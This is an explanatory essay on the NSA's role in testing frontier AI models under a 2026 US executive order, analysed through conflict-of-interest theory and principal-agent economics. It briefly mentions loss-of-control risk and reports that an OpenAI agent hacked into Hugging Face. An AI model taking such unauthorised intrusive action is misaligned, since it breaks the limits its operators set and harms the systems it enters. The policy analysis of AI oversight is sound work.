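# Military control of AI safety monitoring and the conflict of interest in overseeing dual-use AI

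## Who tests powerful AI models, and where the military comes in

Military control of AI safety monitoring means that a defence ministry, or an intelligence agency inside one, tests powerful AI models for dangerous abilities and makes judgements from the results. Safety monitoring covers testing a model's abilities and behaviour, before or after its release, and whatever the testing body (the monitor) does with the results, such as warning the developer, publishing a report or requesting a delay. The arrangement is contentious because some monitors also have an offensive mission, which is to break into, spy on or damage an adversary's computer systems, and the models they test are good tools for doing so. The United States is the main case. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which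 AI models are so capable at hacking that the government should examine them early.

### One ability, two uses

A dual-use AI system has abilities that serve both protection and attack. A model that finds software flaws is a clear example. Large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider read data or run commands without the owner's permission. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it to the software's maker, who sends users a patch. They can also write code that exploits it to break in. Both uses require the same search, so a model that is good at finding flaws can help both defenders and attackers. A flaw that the maker does not know about and that has no fix is called a zero-day.

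In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Anthropic held the model back from general release and shared it with about 150 cyber defence organisations. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 270 bugs with the help of Mythos and other models, according to Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). The NSA also had access to Mythos and, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), was using versions of it experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea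 and Iran.

### What testing involves, and who knows how to do it

In a test before release, the developer gives outside testers access to the model. The testers set it tasks, such as finding a flaw planted in code or breaking into a simulated company network, and score the results. A fixed set of such tasks is called a benchmark, and a threshold is a score that triggers a further step, such as a request for closer examination. After release, testers can study the model as any customer can and collect reports of incidents. Someone still has to judge how a result on a simulated network carries over to real ones, and who should be told about it.

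The skills needed to test a model depend on the risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), distinguishes three kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, including cyber, chemical and biological attacks; malfunctions, including loss of control, where a model acts against its operators' intentions; and effects on society at large, such as mass job losses.

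Cyber testing calls for people who know how to break into systems, and the NSA employs many of them. Biological and chemical testing calls for scientists who can tell whether a model's instructions would work. Uren points out that the NSA lacks this expertise. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, says the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have it. Testing for loss of control calls for machine-learning researchers who study how a model behaves when it has long tasks and little supervision. This risk is no longer hypothetical, since in 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

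### The American bodies

The NSA is a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency inside the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War. Its signals intelligence work involves collecting foreign communications and other electronic signals, including by hacking into foreign networks. The agency also protects its own country's systems. Even its cybersecurity directorate works on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

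The NSA's director also heads US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. General Joshua Rudd holds both posts in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) traces the command to 2009, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered its creation and it absorbed two existing task forces, one for defending networks and one for offensive operations. It still defends the department's networks and critical infrastructure and supplies cyber capabilities for other commanders' campaigns. One officer is therefore responsible for foreign intelligence collection, military cyber attacks and the security of classified and military networks. Proposals to separate the two posts have so far failed, and a 2022 study under the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence favoured keeping them together.

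The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. It began in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. CAISI has no offensive mission. It tests models under voluntary agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

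The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian cyber-defence agency. It protects most civilian federal networks and gives security guidance to organisations such as power companies, hospitals and banks. By the start of 2026, it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon. In April, only some agencies had access to Mythos, including the NSA and CAISI but not CISA, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

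### The dispute of May 2026

Mythos set off a contest inside the Trump administration over who should test such models. At the start of May, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a small White House cyber policy office, was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments deploy (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). The National Cyber Director also pitched an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Commerce officials pushed back. One person described the struggle to the Washington Post as a "knife fight" (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*).

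CAISI's side lost the first round. Commerce announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, but the announcement disappeared from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Post's sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House.

The two sides were arguing about somewhat different questions, one about access to AI models and the other about who should evaluate them. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could serve hacking and cyberdefence, and added that Commerce should have a role too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). His argument supports giving the agencies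 access, but not necessarily putting them in charge of evaluation. Uren made roughly this distinction, arguing that the government should use the intelligence agencies' expertise where they have it but should not let them control the assessment of models, because AI's effects reach far beyond security. OpenAI and others in the industry publicly argued for keeping evaluation under a civilian agency.

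Trump called off a signing in May, hours before the ceremony, saying he disliked parts of the text. An earlier version provided for 90 days of government access before release. The version he signed on 2 June reduced this to 30. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the change because AI companies could now comply without delaying their launches.

### Executive Order 14409, decision by decision

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers testing and divides the work among several officials.

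Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. They must consult several White House officials and the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, which is part of NIST, so CAISI can contribute only through the consultation with NIST's director.

The same three bodies determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The next sentence in the text reads "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", which could refer to the threshold, to the decision on whether a particular model meets it, or to both. Horizon takes it to mean the decision on a particular model. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean both, and objects that one official would then set the standard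 and apply it, with no outside party equipped to catch errors. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials. The list doesn't include the Treasury or Commerce, and the duty to consult doesn't give anyone on it a veto.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that developers "can decline the program" but "can't decline the label." This is true of a model already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. To test an unreleased model, the agency would in practice need the developer's cooperation. The label matters mainly because it determines which models the government asks to see early.

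A developer may give "the Federal Government" access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners are the first outside users, and they may get the model well before the public does. The text does not name the agency that receives it. Developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select the trusted partners, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure, but Liu notes that there are no public criteria for the choice.

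Finally, by its own terms, the order cannot serve as a basis for any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security argues that it could hardly have done otherwise, since a licensing scheme would need authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, contends that a licensing system has developed anyway. On 12 June Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them temporarily unavailable to the public. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group only, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. The think tank makes a fair case that companies are under pressure, but that case is evidence against military control, because Commerce was the department that took models off the market.

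All of this concerns only cyber ability, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Another section of the order creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under the Treasury. A companion directive that Trump signed on 5 June, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, goes further in promoting the use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it orders that the most advanced models be made broadly available to national security staff. These include staff at the NSA.

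### The programme so far

A White House official said in August that the voluntary framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House has not published the framework, and outsiders know about it from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It does not cover open models, which anyone can download. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from across the administration, rather than a single office, would conduct the review.

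If that account is right, the framework's definition is looser than the order's, which is based on a cyber benchmark. The framework also spreads the work of examining models more widely than the order's emphasis on the NSA suggests. But the companies themselves seem unsure who reviews the models and which models count. Those at the August meeting could not photograph the document, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that people in the industry were still asking both questions.

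It is also unclear whether any model has gone through the process. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that "we want access to all the models" and that many conversations with developers were under way. He did not say which companies were involved or whether any had handed over an unreleased system, and Defense One cautioned that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

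On 4 October, Trump had already named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

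The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force will commission a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. The study will cover biosecurity and "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity, so the risks that Executive Order 14409 leaves out are at least on the agenda. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

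### Degrees of military control

Whether all this amounts to military control depends on what the military body actually does. It helps to separate five degrees:

- Advising: military experts give an opinion, and somebody else runs the tests and decides.
- Supplying testers: military staff carry out tests for a civilian body that designed them.
- Owning the test: a military body designs the tasks, sets the threshold and keeps the materials.
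- Deciding on the result: a military official rules on what a result means, for instance whether a model counts as dangerous.
- Controlling publication: a military body determines who else learns the result.

The degrees tend to rise together, but they don't have to. A civilian chief could decide on the results of a test that the military owns, and a military censor could withhold a civilian laboratory's findings. Mistakes are harder for outsiders to correct further down the list, because a civilian chief can overrule an adviser, but nobody can dispute a result they haven't heard of.

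The American arrangement does not sit at any one point on this scale:

| Decision | Who holds it | Degree of military control |
|---|---|---|
| Building the benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Owning the test, jointly with two civilian bodies |
| Setting the threshold | The same three, or on one reading the NSA director | Owning the test, jointly or alone |
| Designating a covered frontier model | NSA director, after consultation | Deciding on the result |
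| Examining a model for up to 30 days | "The Federal Government", reportedly several agencies | Probably supplying testers; the rest is unknown |
| Choosing early users | Developers with "the Federal Government" | Unknown |
| Sharing assessments with developers and researchers | Not clearly assigned | Controlling publication, if the NSA director decides |
| Permitting or blocking release | Nobody, under the order | None |
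| Testing for biological risk or loss of control | Outside the order | None |

The order provides for sharing assessments "as appropriate" but does not make clear who decides what is appropriate. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which followed reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, interprets the order as leaving that decision to the NSA director. The benchmark is classified in any case, so by default the public learns nothing. The military therefore has the most control over the verdict on a model, and quite possibly over who learns of it, and the least control over the model's release.

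The NSA is an intelligence agency, but it is part of the defence department and a serving general runs it, so its decisions count as military in the table. The Director of National Intelligence is a civilian office that commands no forces, so the evaluation centre that the National Cyber Director proposed for it in May would have put testing under intelligence control, but not military control. CISA and the National Cyber Director are civilian national security bodies with defensive missions. Grouping them all as "the security state" would hide important differences, above all whether a body has an offensive mission or answers to someone who does.

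By the same reasoning, Clayton's appointment does not place AI policy under military command. The direct link to the Pentagon is Michael's job on the task force. He is to build the system AI companies will use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). If the defence department also receives those warnings and decides how to respond, its role in safety monitoring will grow beyond tests of cyber ability before release to include the failures of models already in use.

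## What counts as a conflict of interest

An agency that breaks into foreign networks and also grades AI models on how well they could do the same appears to have a conflict of interest, but whether it does depends on how the term is defined. Much of the careful work on the definition comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers often receive money from the companies whose products they prescribe or test.

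### Judgement at risk

*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, influentially defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). The primary interest is the one the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. A secondary interest is anything else that could sway the judgement, such as money.

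*Conflict of Interest* quotes Michael Davis's definition, under which people have a conflict when they are supposed to judge on someone else's behalf and something they want for themselves tends to interfere with their judgement. The problem therefore grows with the amount of discretion they have. An official who reads a number off a dial has little discretion, while one who decides whether a result on a simulated network makes a model dangerous has a great deal.

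In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies, built on Thompson's work. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement or actions regarding a primary one. The definition requires only a risk, so a judge whose brother is the defendant has a conflict of interest from the day she gets the case, even if all her rulings turn out to be fair.

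Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee rates by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely if the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the decision-maker has wide discretion. The harm is more serious if the primary interest is important, the decision affects many people, and the decision-maker is not accountable to anyone independent.

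Being honest doesn't remove a conflict of interest, though people accused of one often defend themselves by saying they are honest. The committee cites social science research suggesting that even small gifts can affect people's decisions without their noticing. Outsiders can rarely establish someone's motives. Most of the people affected by a decision also lack the knowledge to judge it on its merits, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. In *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, Harsha summarises more recent work by Archon Fung and Thompson, who add that officials may deceive themselves about their own motives. They also warn against alleging conflicts of interest too often. One of their examples is an education economist whom the rules kept from working on student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of Americans, still owed money on her own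 student loan.

A conflict of interest is easily confused with bias, corruption, regulatory capture and a conflict of missions. A building inspector who owns shares in a construction company has a conflict of interest as soon as she inspects one of its buildings, even if every report she writes is accurate. If her reports are regularly too lenient, she is biased, and she could be biased without owning any shares. If she takes money to pass an unsafe beam, that is corruption. Regulatory capture happens when the construction industry wins over the inspectorate as a whole, so that the inspectorate's rules and decisions come to suit the builders. If the law orders the inspectorate both to keep buildings safe and to get houses finished quickly, the inspectorate has a conflict of missions, because doing one task better means doing the other worse.

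### Two duties and no private interest

A defender of the NSA's role could say that the agency has only a conflict of missions, because nobody there has a financial stake in a test's outcome, and collecting foreign intelligence and protecting networks are both lawful public tasks. UBC's *Ethics and Conflict of Interest* gives the usual account, in which a private or personal interest conflicts with an official duty and the duty is supposed to take priority. When two official duties conflict, this definition doesn't establish which should take priority.

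The Institute of Medicine committee's own framework supports this objection. It distinguishes a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which someone has two duties and can carry out only one. Its example is a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential but must also prevent the patient from harming others. Either duty could plausibly be primary, so the doctor's dilemma is not a conflict of interest.

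Other agencies besides the NSA have competing duties. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) argues that every US federal agency has to trade off several goals. The Food and Drug Administration must make sure that new drugs are safe, which takes time, and must also get them to patients quickly. The Forest Service manages the same land for timber, grazing, recreation and wildlife. If competing duties were enough for a conflict of interest, the whole government would have one and the term would be useless. On this view, a general who keeps quiet about what a model can do to preserve a source of intelligence has made a policy choice, which does not call the general's fitness to judge into question. If the choice is a bad one, the president or Congress should order different priorities.

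The best reply to this good objection is that an agency's duties rarely bring equal rewards to the people who carry them out. Success at one duty may bring a bigger budget, faster promotion and more standing with the president than success at another. The committee's list of secondary interests includes professional advancement and recognition for achievement as well as money. The committee also treats most secondary interests as legitimate within limits, so the lawfulness of the offensive mission doesn't rule out a conflict of interest. If an official's career depends more on gathering intelligence than on warning hospitals, the official has a personal stake in the intelligence work, which can bias a judgement that the hospitals rely on.

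Institutions can have conflicts of interest as well as individuals. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-transfer trial run by a University of Pennsylvania institute, and investigators later questioned the university's oversight. According to the National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, the company that developed the treatment contributed $25 million to the institute's annual budget, and the university and several of its officials had financial interests in the company. The chapter defines institutional conflicts by financial interests of this kind, so applying the term to an agency that owns no shares and competes for public money goes beyond the medical definition. The extension seems reasonable, since a budget can matter as much to an agency's leaders as a large grant does to a dean.

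The NSA has a conflict of missions whenever a warning would spoil a source of intelligence. It also has a conflict of interest to the extent that its budgets and promotions favour intelligence, which is a factual question. A superior can settle a conflict of missions by ranking the two tasks. In a conflict of interest, the people who apply that ranking gain from favouring one task, so someone else has to make the judgment or at least check it.

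### How effort follows credit

Lopsided rewards can change what people do even if nobody is dishonest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer (the principal) who wants a worker (the agent) to do more than one task. One of their examples is a teacher who is supposed to teach both basic skills, which exams measure, and creative thinking, which they don't. In its simplest form the model works as follows:

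1. The agent gives an amount of attention t₁ to the first task and t₂ to the second. Attention is a single resource, so the agent's personal cost, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total.
2. The principal can't observe attention directly. It sees a signal for each task, equal to the attention plus a random error. For some tasks the error is so large that the signal is worthless.
3. The agent's pay is a fixed sum plus a₁ for each unit of the first signal and a₂ for each unit of the second. The agent therefore chooses t₁ and t₂ to make a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂) as large as possible.
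4. An extra hour costs the agent the same whichever task it goes to. If a₁ is larger than a₂, every hour goes to the first task. The agent is willing to split the time only if the two rates are equal.
5. If nobody can measure the second task, a₂ is in effect zero, and any reward for the first task draws all attention away from the second. When the second task is essential, the principal does best to pay a flat wage and not reward measured success at all.

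The flat wage works because the model assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks when neither task pays more. In a more general version, attention to one task only partly crowds out the other, so a bonus for the visible task shifts only some of the effort. The best bonus for that task then gets smaller as the invisible task becomes more valuable.

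The principal can also change how tasks are divided between agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a principal with two agents does best by giving one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest. The principal can then give the second agent strong incentives without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks.

Suppose a testing team inside an intelligence agency has a spare month with a new model. The team could use the model to get into a foreign network, or it could find out which hospital systems the model can break into and help the hospitals fix them.

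| Job | Value to the public | Chance that superiors see the benefit | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence from a foreign network | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Warning that prevents an attack | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The public would gain more from the warning, but the team would get more than five times as much credit for the intelligence, because people can see a stolen document but not an attack that never happened. At these odds, the warning would have to be worth 540 to earn the same credit.

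Suppose the team cares about both the public and credit. The warning brings 40 more in public value but 44 less in credit, so the team will choose the warning only if it gives public value more than 1.1 times the weight of credit. Conscientious people can make the right choice, but they have to act against their own incentives each time.

Congress does not pay the NSA per stolen document, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's model applies only as far as budgets and promotions respond to visible success. Visibility can also give an agency a reason to warn people. A hospital hack makes the news, and if people learn that an agency knew of the danger and kept quiet, the blame could outweigh the credit for a lot of intelligence. The example assumes that people seldom find out. However, the model covers only where effort goes, and a monitor also decides whether to tell anyone what it has found. The incentive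 to stay silent could be stronger than the incentive to shift effort, because a warning can take up the team's time and also destroy the intelligence source.

### Studies of agencies with competing missions

Biber applies this line of economic theory to the US government and concludes that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones. This can happen even if no industry has captured the agency and its staff are not slacking. Agencies also have trouble correcting the problem themselves, partly out of habit and partly because they need to recruit and keep employees who are committed to the main mission. Biber's evidence consists of some short examples and a long case study of the Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber production first. This evidence makes his account plausible but does not test it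 across agencies.

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation that became a book in 2017, did run such a test. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly all federal programmes, partly on how far each had achieved its goals. Carrigan combined those goal scores for 1,062 programmes into scores from 0 to 100 for 144 agencies. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with another function averaged 47.9. Agencies that only regulated averaged 63.3, though there were only 11 of them, and the 95 that did not regulate averaged 56.2. After he controlled for funding and either political leaning or parent department, the mixed agencies still scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest.

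The details fit the multitask model less well. In mixed agencies, the two kinds of programme scored almost the same, 49.0 and 48.2, but the regulatory programmes should have scored lower if the agencies neglected them in favour of their other work. Carrigan found some support for a different explanation, that staff in mixed agencies are less sure what they are supposed to achieve. In staff surveys, 29% of employees there strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against 32% elsewhere. This accounted for only part of the gap in performance. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), attributes much of the trouble to programmes that force an agency to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. An agency that courts AI developers for access to their models while also judging those models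 is in a similar position.

These scores have obvious weaknesses. The Cato Institute's review of the book notes that the executive branch was rating its own programmes, which is itself something of a conflict of interest. George W. Bush's budget office gave higher marks to agencies with more conservative leanings. More importantly, the scores measure whether programmes met their goals, and an agency can miss its goals even when its judgement isn't distorted. The study compares regulators with other agencies and does not single out intelligence agencies. It also can't rule out that mixed agencies have harder jobs.

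Carrigan's case study of the Minerals Management Service is perhaps more useful here. The agency leased offshore oil fields, regulated drilling and collected the government's oil revenue until the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Many critics blamed the combination of tasks, but Carrigan shows that the revenue staff worked mostly in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the Gulf of Mexico, and had little influence on regulation. Leasing and regulation were closely connected, but Congress and successive presidents had a large part in deciding which took priority. Regulation was a main subject of more than 20 congressional hearings in the agency's first 13 years and of only one in the next 15, while lawmakers pressed for more drilling. An agency's rewards come largely from its political superiors, so a conflict of interest inside a monitoring agency may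 reflect what those superiors want from it.

Separation also made audits harder in this case, because the distant revenue office did not always receive revised production reports from the regulators. Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a formal model in which competing missions harm performance, but keeping them together can still be better if the underlying tasks need close coordination. He finds that coordination becomes more valuable in the same conditions where confusion over goals does the most damage. Similarly, in AI testing, people who break into networks for a living know things about a model's hacking abilities that a separate monitor would have to learn from them.

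### Four testers

An army that tests a rifle its own soldiers will carry has a secondary interest in getting a working rifle, but that interest agrees with the public's, because soldiers die if the rifle jams. The officers who championed the purchase may hope for a pass, which is a real conflict, but the army as a whole has reason to control it. However, if the rifle jams in sand, the army will not want its enemies to know, and so it will not want to disclose the fault to the public either. The same holds for AI. Armed forces that will depend on a model have strong reasons to look for malfunctions, including loss of control, so military testing for reliability is easier to defend than military control over who learns the results.

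An agency that grades a model it also wants to use for hacking is in a more difficult position. By the Institute of Medicine committee's criteria, this is a severe conflict, if one accepts extending them to official missions. The agency values the model for the same ability it is testing, and the relationship is permanent. In the NSA's case, Executive Order 14409 gives the director wide discretion, and the classified benchmark makes independent review difficult. How the conflict could bias the agency depends on the decision. Designating a model prompts the government to ask for early access, so an agency that hopes to share that access has a reason to rate the model's ability high, which a cautious public might welcome. But the agency also has a reason to tell software makers or hospitals less about what the model can do, which conflicts with the public's interest.

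An AI company that tests its own model has the kind of conflict of interest that the medical literature addresses, because a bad result can delay a launch and cost money. Its interests still agree with the public's on some points, since customers will not pay for a model that deletes their files. The company also knows the model better than anyone else does, and excluding it from testing would lose that knowledge. The National Academies committee discusses a similar case, in which a scientist holds the patent on a discovery and is needed to test it safely. The committee would allow the scientist to take part, as an exception and with safeguards. An AI company's results need an outside check, but a check by an intelligence agency introduces a second conflict.

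A commerce ministry that both promotes and tests AI has a reason to be lenient with the industry, although it has no use for a hacking tool. Before the Fukushima meltdown of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was responsible for both promoting and overseeing nuclear power, as the US Atomic Energy Commission once was. CAISI is in this position because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American companies sell their products. The AI companies that argued for civilian evaluation may have wanted testers with broader expertise, or they may have expected more lenient ones. However, Commerce is not always lenient, since it imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

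## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that the NSA has a conflict of interest when it monitors AI models has four premises:

1. The monitor's organisation gains from offensive capability.
2. The monitor's decisions can raise or lower that gain.
3. Outsiders cannot check those decisions.
4. Existing safeguards do not make up for this.

Therefore, its monitoring is subject to a conflict of interest.

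Under the National Academies' definition, a conflict of interest requires only a risk of undue influence. That risk exists if the agency gains from offence and its own decisions affect how much it gains. The claims about outside checks and safeguards concern how serious the conflict is and whether it needs a remedy. A reader could reject both claims and still accept the conclusion, though with less alarm.

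### Premise 1: the agency gains from offensive capability

Much of the evidence is public. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to every model and would make full use of that access. He did not mention hacking, and Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean anything from using a company's online service to running a copy inside a government system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". It also gives the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that their staff do not have to work with weaker models than the public can use.

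The plainest statements about offence come from US Cyber Command, which the NSA's director also leads. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Axios in April that the command intends to use the strongest models it can get, even Chinese ones if its operators want them. His job covers both offensive and defensive operations. The command has dedicated AI funding for the first time this year, and is spending it on trials of commercial models and on infrastructure that lets operators switch between them. Novotny said that part of the military's purpose is "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous", though he ruled out releasing a tool that acts without human oversight.

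Public information about the NSA's own use of the models comes mainly from anonymous sources. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two people in April who said the agency was using Mythos Preview, but could not establish what for. In June the Financial Times reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help adapt it. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful for getting into Chinese or Iranian networks, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) treated any role in offensive missions as unconfirmed. The New York Times later cited current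 and former officials who described experiments in finding weaknesses in four adversaries' networks. Finding a weakness does not mean breaking in, so these reports are better evidence of the agency's interest in offensive use than of any particular attack.

The premise holds even if all the anonymous reports are wrong, because the officer who designates covered frontier models also commands an organisation that openly wants to use the best of them for attack. There is less evidence about personal rewards, since the NSA does not publish how it decides promotions. But agency leaders have obvious reasons to respond to a presidential directive and a new budget line.

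A defender of the NSA would answer that the agency also benefits from defence. A model that can break into a Chinese ministry can probably break into the Pentagon, which gives the agency a strong reason to take the danger seriously. The reported order of events supports this. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency first tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and only later began exploring offensive uses.

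The agency's interests are therefore mixed, but its interest in defense offsets its interest in offense only where both concern the same systems. The NSA is responsible for classified and military networks. Suppose testers learn how a model gets into a common type of mail server. The agency could change the settings on the military's servers and tell nobody else. The military would be safe and the agency's hackers could still use the method abroad, but a hospital with the same server would remain exposed.

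### Premise 2: the agency's decisions affect the gain

Executive Order 14409 creates several points at which a judgement by the NSA could make its offensive work easier or harder. Self-interest pushes in a different direction at different points:

- **Choosing the benchmark's tasks.** The agency has a reason to test what its own operators need, such as moving unnoticed through a well-defended government network. A model that is dangerous mainly to badly defended targets, such as rural hospitals, might then get a low score.
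- **Setting the threshold.** A lower threshold brings more models into the scheme, so the government sees more of them early.
- **Designating a model.** The same interest favours designation in doubtful cases, although an agency that designates too freely may lose the goodwill of developers.
- **Examining a model before release.** A longer examination is a longer head start.
- **Selecting the early users.** Each software maker that gets the model early can fix flaws the agency's hackers might have used. The agency therefore has a reason to prefer a short list, or one made up of its own contractors.
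- **Sharing what the tests reveal.** Silence keeps a useful flaw useful.

Companies and officials have already fought over the length of the head start. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days in the May draft to 14, and the final order has 30. Shortening the period reduces the agency's advantage but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agency uses a new model to find a flaw on the first day. The first outside users get the model when the period ends, take 10 days to find the same flaw, and need another 30 to get a fix installed. The agency's hackers could then use the flaw for 130 days under a 90-day period, 70 under a 30-day period and 54 under a 14-day period.

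All this assumes that the testers are allowed to pass the model, or what they find with it, to the agency's hackers. The order makes early access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use, among other things, so developers could insist that the government only test the model. The order itself does not impose that limit. The most important unknown about this premise is probably whether the unpublished framework does.

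#### Models reportedly rejected or pulled back

In practice the monitor may have more influence than the order gives it. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

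He did not name the models, explain the decisions or identify a source. He also attributed the rejections to the administration, not specifically to the NSA, so he may have been counting cases already public, such as the Commerce Department's export controls in June.

Two days later, the NSA responded that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). This denial is narrow because the quoted statement does not mention any particular model, and an agency could hold up one model for a month without slowing technology in general. The NSA also did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, another claim from the same week (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

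If VandeHei is right, the monitor can affect its own head start far more than a 30-day limit suggests. But his report is not evidence that the monitor had a selfish motive. The models may have been held back because they were dangerous, and he described the government's handling of the encryption problem as "smart, proactive thinking".

#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

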